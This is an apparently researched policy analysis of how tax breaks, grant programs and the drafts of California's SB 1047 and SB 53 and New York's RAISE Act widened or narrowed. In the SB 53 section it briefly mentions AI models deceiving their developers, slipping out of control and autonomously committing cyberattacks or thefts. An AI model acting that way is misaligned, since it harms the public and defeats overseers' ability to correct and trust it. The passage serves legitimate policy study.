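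The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not apply this test, because companies did not normally tell it what a drug had cost to develop or what they would charge. According to the history *Orphans in the Market*, Marion Finkel, who ran the FDA's orphan drug office, proposed replacing the test with a limit of about 100,000 American patients. Abbey Meyers, who represented patients with rare diseases, took her aside during a break in a meeting and asked for 200,000, because the lower figure would exclude Tourette syndrome, multiple sclerosis and narcolepsy. Congress adopted the 200,000 limit in 1984.

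It also kept the old test as an alternative route for more common diseases. Nobody lost eligibility, and companies with profitable drugs for rare diseases gained it. This horizontal widening soon mattered more than the original definition. According to Herder, nearly all of the more than 2,000 designations that companies obtained between 1983 and 2011 relied on the patient count. Each disease had to be rare, but *Incentives for orphan drug research and development in the United States* reports that the government listed 6,819 rare diseases in 2008, affecting an estimated 20 to 25 million Americans.

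The patient count was easier to apply than the profitability test, but a drug for a rare disease can still be profitable. A drug that costs $200,000 a year needs only 5,000 patients to bring in $1 billion a year. In 1985 Congress extended the marketing rights to cover patentable drugs, because some patents would expire before or soon after approval. Genentech and Eli Lilly had been developing human growth hormone since the late 1970s, but applied for orphan status only after that amendment. Meyers herself told Congress that the companies would have developed the drug anyway.

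Companies also found ways to use the definition without any change in its wording. If a drug could treat four conditions that each affected 125,000 people, a company that sought approval for one condition at a time could meet the 200,000 limit four times, even though the drug could help 500,000 people in all. A competitor of the biotechnology company Amgen called this "salami slicing" in 1990, when Amgen had orphan status for an anemia drug that it knew might have other uses. Another drug, for a pneumonia common among people with AIDS, got orphan status when doctors had identified few AIDS patients and kept it as the epidemic enlarged the market.

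In 1990 Congress passed a bill to withdraw orphan status once a drug's target population exceeded 200,000, but President George H. W. Bush pocket-vetoed it. A 1991 bill to cap sales at $200 million died without a vote. Patient groups were divided. Meyers wanted to exclude blockbusters, while the head of the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation argued that patients needed the companies that blockbuster profits attracted. The FDA tightened its rules against dividing common diseases into small groups to qualify, first in 1992 and again in 2013, when it began requiring companies to show why a drug would be inappropriate for patients outside the chosen group.

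*Pharmaceutical policy and innovation for rare diseases* records that Congress eventually cut the credit's rate from 50 to 25 percent of trial costs. The 2017 law that made this cut also repealed section 199, but it left the credit's definition unchanged. Even at the lower rate, the credit cost $1.96 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the Treasury Department's *Tax Expenditures Fiscal Year 2027*, which projects a cost of $33.2 billion over the following ten years.

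The lower rate probably hurt unprofitable drugs more than profitable ones. A company may abandon a marginal project when its subsidy halves, but it has reason to finish a potential blockbuster either way. If the wider definition led Congress to cut the rate, the change in definition harmed the credit's original purpose. But the wider definition may not have caused the cut, because Congress was looking for revenue to pay for general tax cuts in 2017 and might have reduced a narrower credit too.

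Herder thinks the patient count led the law away from its purpose, which was to help people whom the market neglects. *Orphans in the Market* reaches a more mixed conclusion. Profits from early orphan drugs paid for work on other rare diseases, and biotechnology companies did more for these patients than the older drug industry had. The wider law may have helped more patients than the narrow one while wasting money on drugs that needed no help.

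Congress widened a related benefit in 2025. When it let Medicare, the federal health program for older people, negotiate some drug prices in 2022, it exempted drugs that treated only one rare disease. A company that won approval for a second disease could lose the exemption. The 2025 tax and spending law extended the exemption to drugs for several rare diseases, starting with 2028 prices. The Congressional Budget Office first estimated the cost at $4.9 billion over ten years, then raised its estimate to $8.8 billion within months. The change removed a reason not to study a drug's other uses, but it also kept some very lucrative cancer drugs out of price negotiations for longer.

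### Black liquor

Congress created the alternative fuel mixture credit in a 2005 highway law to encourage substitutes for gasoline and diesel. The credit was worth 50 cents for each gallon of alternative fuel that a business mixed with conventional fuel and sold or used as fuel. A companion credit for unmixed alternative fuels covered only fuel for vehicles and boats, but the mixture credit had no such limit.

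Cooking wood into pulp produces a dark liquid called black liquor, which paper mills have burned to power their plants since the 1930s. In late 2008 mills began to claim the credit by adding a small amount of diesel to the liquor, so the government was paying them to add fossil fuel to a renewable fuel they already burned. International Paper alone recorded about $2.1 billion in credits for 2009.

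The wording had changed slightly before this apparently unforeseen use. The 2005 law covered "liquid hydrocarbons" made from plant matter and other biomass. A 2007 technical corrections law replaced that phrase with "liquid fuel". Hydrocarbons contain only hydrogen and carbon, and black liquor also contains a good deal of oxygen, so the edit probably made the mills' claims easier to defend. Someone comparing the two texts would have recorded a small horizontal widening, but would not have learned from them that an entire industry could qualify by adding diesel to its boilers.

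Legislators widened Section 199 by writing in additional categories that people had asked for, so opponents could see the changes and object. The paper mills needed no new vote to qualify for the tax break in 2008. Their use was close to relabeling, since they kept doing almost the same thing as before. A drafter could have prevented this by requiring the fuel to replace gasoline or diesel, or by paying only for an increase over past use.

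Congress had to write specific exclusions to reverse this expansion. The mixture credit lapsed for most fuels at the end of 2009, and when Congress revived it a year later, it excluded fuels from paper and pulp production. By then, the Internal Revenue Service's lawyers had concluded that black liquor could also qualify for a separate, more generous biofuel credit. Congress closed that route in March 2010, which official estimates said would save about $24 billion over ten years. Legislators were looking for ways to pay for health care legislation, so the savings gave them a strong reason to act. The mixture credit continued for other fuels, and the Treasury Department estimates that it reduced fuel tax receipts by $780 million in fiscal 2025 and will not reduce them in later years.

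### The research credit in 1986

The federal research credit began in 1981 as a temporary measure that gave companies 25 percent of the increase in their research spending over a base period. Congress defined research mostly by an existing tax rule about deducting "research or experimental" costs, and added a few exclusions. It had written the older rule to settle when a business could deduct its costs, which matters less than whether the business gets a subsidy.

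By the mid-1980s the Treasury and the congressional tax committees thought companies were claiming the research tax credit for ordinary product development. The Reagan administration proposed renewing the credit with a definition aimed at technological innovation. Congress did so in the Tax Reform Act of 1986 and reduced the rate to 20 percent.

An activity had to meet every part of the new definition. The research had to seek technological information that the company intended to use in a new or improved product or process. Nearly all of the work had to involve a process of experimentation aimed at qualities such as performance or reliability, not style or taste. Congress excluded market research, routine data collection, the copying of existing products, and most software that a company wrote for its own use. A food company could still claim for experiments on a preservative, for example,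 but not for a survey of customers' flavor preferences.

Under rules the Treasury issued in 2001, research qualified for the tax break only if it went beyond what skilled professionals in the field already knew. Companies objected that this would exclude much useful work, and the Treasury dropped the requirement in 2003. Most of the 1986 statutory definition is still in force.

The research credit is large even though Congress narrowed the definition of qualifying research in 1986. The Treasury Department estimates its cost at $36.1 billion in fiscal 2025 and $476.9 billion over the following ten years. American companies do far more research than they did in 1986, and Congress has since added a simpler formula and made the credit permanent. The 1986 law also changed the credit's rate and the general corporate tax rate, so it is hard to tell how much the narrower definition saved. The case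 shows that Congress can take eligibility away from companies that already claim a tax break, but not that doing so controls the cost for long.

### Opportunity Zones in 2025

Congress created Opportunity Zones in 2017 to draw private investment into poor areas. Investors who put their capital gains into a zone could postpone the tax on those gains, and owed no tax on the growth of the new investment if they held it for ten years. Governors chose the zones from lists of eligible census tracts, small areas that typically contain a few thousand people.

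Congress took the eligibility test for Opportunity Zones almost unchanged from the New Markets Tax Credit. A tract qualified if at least 20 percent of its residents were poor, or if its median family income was no more than 80 percent of the median for the surrounding area or state. Governors could also include a limited number of better-off tracts next to poor ones. Critics complained that some of the chosen tracts were already attracting investors, and that a high poverty rate could simply mean that many students lived there.

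The 2025 tax and spending law made the program permanent but tightened this test. The income limit fell to 70 percent of the median. A tract can still qualify through its poverty rate, but only if its median income is no more than 125 percent of the area's. The law also ended the allowance for neighboring tracts. It let governors begin nominating new zones on July 1, 2026, to take effect at the start of 2027.

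Suppose a tract near a university has a poverty rate of 25 percent because of its students, but its median family income is 140 percent of the area's. It qualified under the 2017 test but fails the new one. The same is true of a tract with a poverty rate of 15 percent and a median income at 75 percent of the area's.

Congress did not make the program less generous to investors. For investments after 2026, they can exclude 10 percent of the postponed gain after five years, or 30 percent if they invest through a rural fund. The Treasury Department estimates that the program will raise $7.8 billion in fiscal 2026 and $12.8 billion in 2027, then cost money again from 2028. The revenue in those two years comes from taxes that investors postponed under the original rules, so it does not measure savings from the stricter test. The effect on poor areas will take years to appear.

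Congress narrowed both tax breaks while renewing them, which counts against the prediction that renewals widen benefits. In each case, it removed uses that were hard to defend. The renewal may have made this easier. The research credit had expired before the 1986 law revived it, and the existing Opportunity Zones were temporary, so claimants who lost eligibility were not losing a permanent benefit. Both changes were also part of large tax bills, in which any money saved could pay for something else.

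### Expansion as a form of repeal

*Transforming Tax Expenditures* (Speck 2024) argues that a radical enough expansion of a tax break can have the same effect as repeal, provided Congress adjusts tax rates to match, whereas these histories treat expansion as the opposite of reform. For example, if a fifth of taxpayers claim a $500 deduction, Congress could repeal it and lower everyone's tax rate, or give it to everyone and raise the rate.

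In a simple version of his example, five people each earn $10,000 and face a 20 percent tax. Only one can claim the deduction, and the government needs to keep collecting $9,900 in total.

| Policy | Tax rate | Former sole claimant pays | Each other person pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person has the deduction | 20% | $1,900 | $2,000 |
| Congress repeals it | 19.8% | $1,980 | $1,980 |
| Everyone receives it | about 20.84% | $1,980 | $1,980 |

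The last two policies produce identical tax bills, and under both the former claimant has lost the advantage. When incomes differ, Congress has to adjust several tax rates to get the same result. Speck works through more complicated cases of this kind.

The argument depends heavily on the rate increase. If Congress widens a deduction and leaves rates alone, it has only cut taxes. Speck acknowledges that the equivalence is unlikely to hold in practice, partly because voters notice tax rates more than definitions. Politicians may find it easier to give everyone a deduction than to raise rates to pay for it.

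Section 199 still favored some industries over others, though less precisely than its original sponsors had wanted. It covered more than a third of corporate income, which weakened its preference for manufacturing, but banks and most retailers got very little. An AI safety credit that covered much of a developer's ordinary product work could likewise favor safety work less precisely.

### What case histories cannot show

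Journalists had good reason to write about coffee and black liquor, but nobody has a similar reason to write about a definition that has stayed the same for forty years. Suppose that out of 100 tax breaks, 10 widened, 10 narrowed and 80 did not change. If reporters covered eight of the widenings, two of the narrowings and none of the stable ones, a reader would conclude from those ten cases that 80 percent of tax breaks widen, when only 10 percent did.

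These five cases don't show whether tax breaks widen more often than they narrow. The three that widened, Section 199 and the breaks for orphan drugs and black liquor, are well known because they went wrong in memorable ways, and the research credit and Opportunity Zones are useful here because they narrowed. The cases do show that lobbyists can get categories added in conference committee, that an agency's inability to apply a test can lead to a looser one, that companies can exploit wording nobody expected them to use, and that Congress sometimes takes eligibility away.

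Some expansions of tax breaks also go unnoticed, so the bias could run either way. The law that created section 199 let people who fish for a living average their income over several years, as farmers already could. The Treasury Department still lists the tax break under "Income averaging for farmers", at a cost of about $220 million a year. The change caused no scandal and was arguably sensible, since fishing incomes fluctuate too.

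The Treasury's current list has 175 tax breaks. To estimate how often definitions widen, a researcher could draw a random sample from that list and from older editions, which would include provisions Congress has since repealed. The researcher would then have to compare each provision's text as introduced, as enacted, and after every later amendment.

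## Case histories of targeted grant programs that spread

A targeted program directs spending to a limited set of places, people or purposes. It can spread when Congress rewrites the statute, when the agency approves more recipients under the same statute, or when an allocation formula divides the money more evenly. A reader who compares bill texts will see the first change but often miss the other two. All three affected Model Cities, a program that ran from 1966 to 1974 and was supposed to show that concentrated federal help could rebuild a poor neighborhood.

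### Model Cities before there was a bill

In 1964 a presidential task force proposed testing rebuilding and social services together in two or three "demonstration cities". Walter Reuther, who led the auto workers' union, read the proposal and urged President Lyndon Johnson to try it in six large cities. A second task force raised the number to 66 in late 1965. According to *Into the Wild Blue Yonder* (von Hoffman, 2011), Senator Abraham Ribicoff persuaded its members that Congress would not consider funding the program unless many cities could take part.

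In *Oral History Transcript* (1988), Joseph Califano, Johnson's domestic policy adviser, said the plan he took to the president had six cities of more than 500,000 people, ten of between 250,000 and 500,000, and fifty smaller ones. He also read out a colleague's note from that December, which described Ribicoff's "fear of a contest in which some cities win and others lose". Ribicoff was inclined to open the program to every city that wanted to join, but the colleague thought the cost would be far too high.

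The list grew elevenfold, from Reuther's six to 66, before Congress saw a bill. It later grew to 150, a factor of about 2.3. Someone who used the introduced bill as a baseline would miss the earlier, proportionally larger expansion.

### What Congress changed in the text

The bill that Johnson sent to Congress in January 1966 did not specify how many cities would take part. Robert Weaver, the housing secretary, told legislators to expect 60 to 70. *The Model Cities Program* (Hetzel and Pinsky, 1969) compares the bill with the statute. Hetzel and Pinsky were lawyers at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which ran the program. The table classifies the main changes they list.

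| Change between bill and statute | Effect on scope |
|---|---|
| New emphasis on cities of all sizes | Encourages smaller recipients, which the bill had not excluded |
| Grants may not pay for a city's general administration or replace money it had already committed | Narrows the permitted uses |
| HUD no longer has to favor plans that counteract segregation | Removes a purpose |
| HUD may not require school busing as a condition of aid | Limits what HUD can demand |
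| No federal coordinator's office in each city | Same scope, weaker administration |
| Planning grants cover 80 percent of costs instead of 90 | Same scope, less generous |

Congress's changes to the text narrowed this program at least as much as they widened it. The limits on grants were a sensible precaution, since a city could otherwise have relabeled its existing work and paid for it with the new money. The emphasis on cities of all sizes had little legal force because it went into the act's opening section of findings and purposes, but it gave HUD good reason to choose small places.

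One grant recipient was Smithville, Tennessee, which joined with its county and four other small municipalities. Smithville was the hometown of Joe Evins, who chaired the House subcommittee that set HUD's budget. Portland and Lewiston, Maine, also benefited from the program, though it was meant for much larger places. In *Model Cities, Housing, and Renewal Policy in Portland, Maine*, Bauman credits Senator Edmund Muskie, who had steered the bill through Congress.

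### How 66 cities became 150

Historians usually describe the second expansion as part of the bargain that got the bill passed. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Model Cities* describes a plan for 66 cities and $2.3 billion that became one for 150 places and $900 million. According to von Hoffman, the White House offered members of Congress the prospect of grants for their districts in 1966, and the expected number of places grew to about 150.

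Documents from the time suggest a slower process. Resources' *Demonstration Cities*, written soon after the act passed, still put the expected number of winners at "some sixty or seventy." Weaver gave the same range to a House appropriations subcommittee in 1967. The General Accounting Office (1972), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that HUD gave planning grants to 75 cities in the spring of 1968 and to 75 more that fall. HUD officials told the auditors they had added the second group because Congress had appropriated more money.

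Both accounts could be right if the White House made private promises in 1966 that HUD took two years to keep. Either way, the act did not set the number of cities at 66 or 150. HUD doubled the number by designating more cities, and a reader comparing the two texts would find only the phrase about cities of all sizes.

HUD also let the program cover more of each city. Its guidelines had limited the target neighborhood to 10 percent of a city's population. In April 1969 the new housing secretary, George Romney, dropped that limit but insisted that the program would not expand to whole cities. Two years later the Nixon administration began an experiment that included a citywide version of the program.

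### The money per city

By the usual figures, the average city's share fell from about $35 million to $6 million. These figures exaggerate the dilution because the totals behind them cover different periods. The $900 million was for two years, while the $2.3 billion was probably for the program's whole life, which HUD's *The Model Cities Program* gives as one year of planning and five of action. Califano describes a White House draft from December 1965 that put the cost of three years at close to $1 billion, which also fits with the $2.3 billion being a long-term total.

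The $2.3 billion came to $460 million a year over five years of action, and the act authorized almost as much, $450 million a year. Congress then appropriated much less. Johnson requested $400 million in grants for the first year of action and praised a Senate committee for voting all of it, but Congress finally appropriated $200 million. It appropriated $312.5 million the next year.

| Stage | Average per year | Cities | Per city per year |
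|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal, early 1966 | $460 million | 66 | $7.0 million |
| Authorization, at the eventual number of cities | $450 million | 150 | $3.0 million |
| Appropriations for fiscal 1968 and 1969 | $256 million | 150 | $1.7 million |

The average fell by about three-quarters. The larger number of cities explains nearly all of the drop from $7.0 million to $3.0 million, and Congress's reluctance to appropriate what it had authorized explains the rest. With the same appropriations, 66 cities would have received $3.9 million each.

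The addition of the second group doubled the number of cities, while the appropriation rose by 56 percent between the two fiscal years. In the formula sB, the program's budget (B) grew, but not by enough to maintain the amount going to the cities already in the program.

Although HUD spread the program across many cities, its grant formula kept some of the money concentrated. The formula reflected a neighborhood's poverty, unemployment and similar problems, along with the city's population. By April 1971 HUD had awarded about $704 million to 139 cities, an average of $5.1 million each. Chicago received $38 million in 1969 and $53 million in 1970, according to the Encyclopedia of Chicago's *Model Cities*. If the auditors' total includes both sums, Chicago alone had 13 percent of the money and the other 138 cities averaged $4.4 million.

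### Whether the spread ruined Model Cities

An interagency study in 1969 concluded that federal funds could not meet the needs of 150 cities and that there were too few staff to serve them all. Model Cities was supposed to attract other federal grants to the same neighborhoods, so each new city also competed for the budgets and attention of other departments, which were reluctant to change their priorities.

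Spreading the Model Cities money more thinly may have reduced its effect more than proportionally. Suppose it takes $20 million to turn a neighborhood around, and anything less pays for useful services but changes little else. A $60 million budget could then transform three neighborhoods, but if it were split evenly among ten, it would transform none, and nobody would learn whether the idea works. This is especially harmful to a demonstration program, because its main product is evidence. Nobody established whether Model Cities had such a threshold, or where it was.

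Von Hoffman argues that the program's vague aims and contradictory methods would have hampered it however much Congress had spent. HUD had to coordinate agencies it could not command, and the administration weakened the system for coordinating them even before Congress removed the federal coordinators. In Philadelphia, the city government and a neighborhood council fought in court over who would control the planning, and charges of corruption followed.

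Many local programs still opened health clinics, day-care centers and job agencies that residents valued. The agencies also gave Black and Hispanic professionals a way into city governments that had excluded them. Adding cities made it less likely that Model Cities would prove its original theory, but residents of those cities benefited somewhat.

### Aid to depressed areas

The Area Redevelopment Act of 1961 offered loans and grants to places with persistent unemployment. Senator Paul Douglas of Illinois had proposed it in the 1950s, mainly for declining industrial towns. Semer (1980), in *Oral History Transcript*, describes Douglas's alliance with John Sparkman of Alabama, who sat with him on the Senate banking committee. Douglas also represented the coal country of southern Illinois, which Semer thought had more in common with the rural South than with northern cities.

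The bill came to cover poor farming counties as well as industrial towns, which gave southern legislators a reason to support a program that would otherwise have helped mostly the North. President Eisenhower vetoed two versions before President Kennedy signed one.

About a third of American counties qualified under the 1961 act. Congress replaced the program in 1965 with the Economic Development Administration and later added more ways to qualify. By the end of the 1970s, more than four-fifths of Americans lived in an eligible area, so the label "depressed" hardly distinguished one place from another.

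Eligibility did not guarantee a grant, however. The agency still chose among applications, so it could have sent most of its money to the poorest places even when nearly everywhere qualified. The eligibility figures measure how far the definition had widened, so they cannot establish how widely the agency spread its money.

### Community development block grants

In August 1974 Congress replaced Model Cities and several other urban programs with the Community Development Block Grant, which gives local governments a sum to spend on a broad list of activities. The Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations' *Community Development* (1977) traces how the legal terms had changed. In the Housing Act of 1949, urban redevelopment meant buying land, clearing slums and selling the sites to private developers. A 1954 law replaced that term with "urban renewal", which also covered restoring and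 conserving existing buildings. The 1974 act listed objectives and eligible activities but did not define "community development".

The commission found that cities with limited funds picked a few items from the list, so a local program was often only part of the comprehensive effort Congress had described. An AI safety program with a similarly long list could have the same problem. A recipient could satisfy the law by working on one item, and the law would not ensure that anyone worked on the hardest item.

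The act entitled every city of more than 50,000 people, and certain counties of more than 200,000, to a grant. HUD no longer had to choose among applicants, which removed the competition that Ribicoff had feared. But because the population thresholds were fixed, more places qualified as they grew. The number of entitled cities and counties rose from about 600 in 1975 to about 1,200 by the 2010s, and much of the increase required no change in the law.

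Congress appropriated about $2.4 billion for the program in its first year and $3.3 billion for 2023, a fall of roughly three-quarters after inflation. With a constant budget, doubling the number of recipients would have halved the average grant, so the shrinking budget reduced it more than the increase in recipients did.

This is some evidence against the idea that a wide program attracts enough support to raise its budget. The recipients did not prevent a long decline, but they may have helped prevent the program's abolition, which the first Trump administration repeatedly proposed and Congress refused.

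### A security program that stayed concentrated

The Urban Areas Security Initiative, which pays for counterterrorism planning, equipment and training, began in 2003 with seven cities. Within weeks the Department of Homeland Security extended it to 30 urban areas, and by 2010 it covered 64. Most of the growth came from the department's yearly decisions about which areas faced enough risk to qualify.

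The list of areas grew, but the money stayed much more concentrated. In 2010 the department reserved about 63 percent of it for the ten areas at highest risk. The next year Congress cut the budget and pressed the department to concentrate the money further, and the department dropped more than half of the areas.

| Fiscal year | Urban areas | Total | Share for the highest-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
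| 2010 | 64 | $833 million | About 63% for 10 areas |
| 2011 | 31 | $663 million | About 82% for 11 areas |

The total, B, fell by a fifth, but the highest-risk group's allocation rose slightly, from about $525 million to about $540 million, because its share, s, rose enough to offset the cut. The number of areas later increased again but was still well below 64 in 2023.

One protection was the annual risk ranking, which gave officials a reason to refuse a city or drop one that had previously qualified. Another was probably a separate grant program for states, which let a senator from a rural state get security money without putting a town on the urban list. The Patriot Act of 2001 guaranteed each state at least 0.75 percent of the state program's money, so the fifty states shared at least 37.5 percent of it without regard to risk.

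In 2007 Congress halved the state minimum and moved toward allocating more of the state money by risk, so even the program that had met the demand to spread money widely became more targeted. Separate budgets for broad AI safety research and for catastrophic-risk work could offer similar protection, but only as long as legislators did not move money between them.

Officials can also rank risk more easily than many other grant purposes, or at least appear to. A federal list of the cities most likely to be attacked had some credibility after 2001, but officials have no comparable record of AI catastrophes to use in ranking research proposals.

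### Statistical evidence on geographic spread

Case histories of grants have the same selection problem as case histories of tax breaks, so studies of many programs are better for judging what usually happens. For example, Stein and Bickers's study of federal assistance is evidence against near-universal spread.

Political scientist Frances Lee tested one possible cause of spread in *Representation and Public Policy* (1998). Every state has two senators, so small states have far more Senate votes per resident than large ones. Lee found that this overrepresentation predicted more federal domestic assistance per person in the 1980s, after accounting for differences in need and political influence. The relationship was strongest for distributive programs in which Congress wrote the allocation rules itself, leaving agencies little discretion.

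The state security grants guaranteed each state at least 0.75 percent of the money. Wyoming had about 0.17 percent of the country's population in 2003, so the minimum gave it more than four times its share by population. A formula can therefore spread money widely without adding any eligible places or purposes to the statute.

Lee's result is compatible with agencies responding to politics. Arnold's *Congress and the Bureaucracy* describes how officials can place projects in a member's district in return for the member's support for their program. The choice of Smithville looks like such a trade, though one example cannot show how often HUD made them. Agency discretion allowed the security program to stay concentrated but also allowed Model Cities to double, so discretion alone does not keep a program targeted.

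### Spread as the price of passage

Comparing Model Cities as enacted with a fully funded program in six cities assumes that Congress would have passed the smaller program. On his first full day as president, Johnson heard an adviser describe pilot projects against poverty in a few cities and thought that such a program could never get through Congress (Banfield, 1973, *Making a New Federal Program*).

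In 1966, even a bill meant to cover only 60 or 70 cities had poor prospects. The *New York Times* reported in May that it appeared dead, and the White House responded with a large lobbying campaign. *Model Cities, Senator Muskie and Creative Federalism* (Nicoll, 2015) recounts that Muskie doubted the bill could pass the Senate. If it had failed, the original 66 cities would have received no grants.

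If the annual budget is the same under either bill, a city on the original list gets roughly 44 percent (66/150) as much from the wider program. The city is better off with the wider bill only if adding the other cities makes passage more than about 2.3 times as likely. Raising the chance from 30 percent to 80 percent would be enough, but raising it from 50 percent to 80 percent would not.

Nobody knows how likely Congress was to pass a bill with a short list of cities. The main evidence that it would not have passed is the judgment of experienced politicians, some of whom had their own reasons to prefer a long list. Congress never voted on a six-city version, and the planners had given up on it before the bill existed, so they may have conceded more than they needed to. The same Congress passed a great deal of ambitious social legislation. The security program later began with only seven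 cities, though it followed a terrorist attack and soon expanded.

The calculation also covers only dollars. A city that wanted a clinic was much better off with 44 percent of the money than with none. But a thinly funded program could be worse than a delay for people who wanted to find out whether a concentrated effort could transform a neighborhood, because disappointing results might discredit an idea the program had never properly tried.

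## Successive bill texts on the safety duties of frontier AI developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to plan for catastrophes and report serious incidents. The costs fall on a few companies that can afford lobbyists, so the models predict that such duties will narrow before enactment. Most of them did, but legislators widened the definition of a catastrophe in one respect, and Illinois adopted an audit requirement that California and New York had dropped.

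### California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Under an early text, as summarized by the Senate Judiciary Committee, a developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude" the possibility that a model had a "hazardous capability", or came close to having one, before declaring the model safe. A model had a hazardous capability if people could use it to cause certain harms that would be significantly harder to cause without it, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

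Later versions were less demanding. A late text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* banned the use or release of a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", so a developer could accept a reasonable risk. Inside Global Tech summarizes critical harms in the bill that passed as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The list ended with other grave harms of comparable severity.

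Companies influenced these changes. Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements* (2024) reports that amendments removed criminal penalties and limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent threats to public safety, and links both changes to input from the technology community. In July, the AI developer Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. In August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new text was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It thought the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks, but it wasn't certain.

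The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations at a cost of over $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It also covered some fine-tuned versions of those models. Fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computation used to train a model, and 30 percent for repeat offenses.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it left out smaller specialized models, which might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of large systems. Raising or lowering the computation threshold could address only one of these objections. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation.

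### How SB 53 changed in the summer of 2025

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began in early 2025 with protections for whistleblowers and a plan for public computing. He added disclosure duties for developers in July, after the experts reported. The enacted law is therefore much broader than the bill as introduced. The July text is a better baseline for tracking changes to the safety duties because it was the first to contain most of them.

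The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analyzed the bill in September, shortly before it passed. Its July analysis contains the earlier wording, and the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces the enacted definitions. The table compares the July 8 text with the enacted text.

| Clause | July 8 text | Enacted text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 people | More than 50 people | Vertical widening |
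| Scale of the event | "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "single incident" | Narrowing |
| Cyberattacks | A model can "conduct or assist in" one | A model carries one out with no meaningful human oversight | Narrowing |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or any serious or violent felony, with "limited human intervention" | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight | Mostly narrowing |
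| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury | Narrowing |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Narrowing |
| A model deceiving its developer | Reportable outside a test designed to elicit it | Also has to show materially increased catastrophic risk | Narrowing |

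The casualty threshold fell from 100 to 50. The committee's September list of major changes omits this one, and nobody appears to have recorded who asked for it. Companies had little reason to resist it, because a developer that checks whether its model can help someone make a nerve agent would run much the same tests at either threshold.

The change to cyberattacks probably matters more. The committee described it only as "collapsing" the definition of dangerous capabilities into that of catastrophic risk, but the wording also changed. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to write malicious software, directs the attack itself, and does $5 billion of damage to a power grid. The July text covered this because the model assisted in a cyberattack. The enacted text doesn't seem to, because the gang supervised the attack. It does still cover a model that gives a person "expert-level assistance"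 in making a weapon.

Removing "scheme, or course of conduct" could exclude harm that accumulates slowly. If an autonomous model stole $2 million from each of 600 companies over a year, the total would be $1.2 billion. A court might treat the thefts as one scheme but 600 separate incidents, each far below $1 billion.

The narrower definition of a reportable incident also removes some early warnings. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The July text required a developer to tell the state within 15 days if a foreign intelligence service stole its weights. The enacted text requires this only if the theft results in death or injury, by which time the warning is much less useful.

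Legislators also added exclusions to the definition of catastrophic risk for information that is publicly available in similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute. SB 1047 had contained versions of the exclusions for public information and other software. Another provision says that a fall in the value of a company's shares, which bad news alone can cause, does not count as property damage.

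### Which developers SB 53 covers

The July 8 text applied to anyone who had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The committee then added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid burdening startups, and by September the threshold was $500 million. Developers below it still have to publish a short report on each new frontier model and report critical incidents, but the fines in the penalty clause apply only to developers above it.

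Another amendment limited the duties to frontier models, whereas the July text had also applied to a covered developer's smaller general-purpose models. The enacted threshold includes computation used after the original training run. For example, a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations becomes a frontier model if its developer uses another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behavior.

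In the dispute over revenue, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued for broader coverage rather than an exemption. They said the bill should cover risky models whatever the size of their developer, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. The governor's experts had also warned against thresholds based on a developer's size. Following this advice would have extended the duties to more companies, including competitors of the trade groups' larger members, though the argument is reasonable whatever the groups' motive.

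### Who asked for the California changes

According to the committee, legislators narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, likewise reports that the law became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. Besides changing the definitions, legislators:

- removed independent audits, which the committee had added in July and which would have started in 2030
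- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- let developers send the state confidential summaries of risks from models they use internally, instead of publishing the assessments
- took away the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers, and told a state department to make recommendations instead
- removed contractors, such as outside testers, from the whistleblower protections.

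Anthropic supported this version. It told legislators that the bill would formalize what it and other leading developers already did, and that without a law, companies could face growing incentives to cut back their safety programs to compete. One would expect this position from a company that already pays for safety testing and wants its rivals to do the same.

SB 53 also contains a benefit provision, which stayed broad while the duties shrank. It creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The consortium must try to place the cluster within the University of California, and the speaker of the Assembly appoints three of its 14 members from labor organizations. The university and several unions are listed as supporters of the bill. They may have had other reasons, but the pattern fits the idea that identifiable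 recipients help keep a benefit broad. CalCompute cannot proceed until it receives an appropriation.

### New York's RAISE Act before it passed

New York legislators had already narrowed the RAISE Act by the time both houses passed it in June 2025. An earlier Senate print required annual independent audits and protected whistleblowers. It also held developers responsible for harm done by other people if the developers' activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely".

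The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that passed, has no audit requirement or whistleblower section. A developer's activities now had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, which also had to be foreseeable and preventable. Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, explained that state labor law already covered most of what the whistleblower section did, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

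Two later accounts get this history wrong. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, states that New York passed an audit requirement and then removed it, but the text that passed contained none. The California committee's September 2025 analysis attributes whistleblower penalties to the RAISE Act, but legislators had removed those penalties before the June vote. The analysis's footnote links to an earlier version of the bill.

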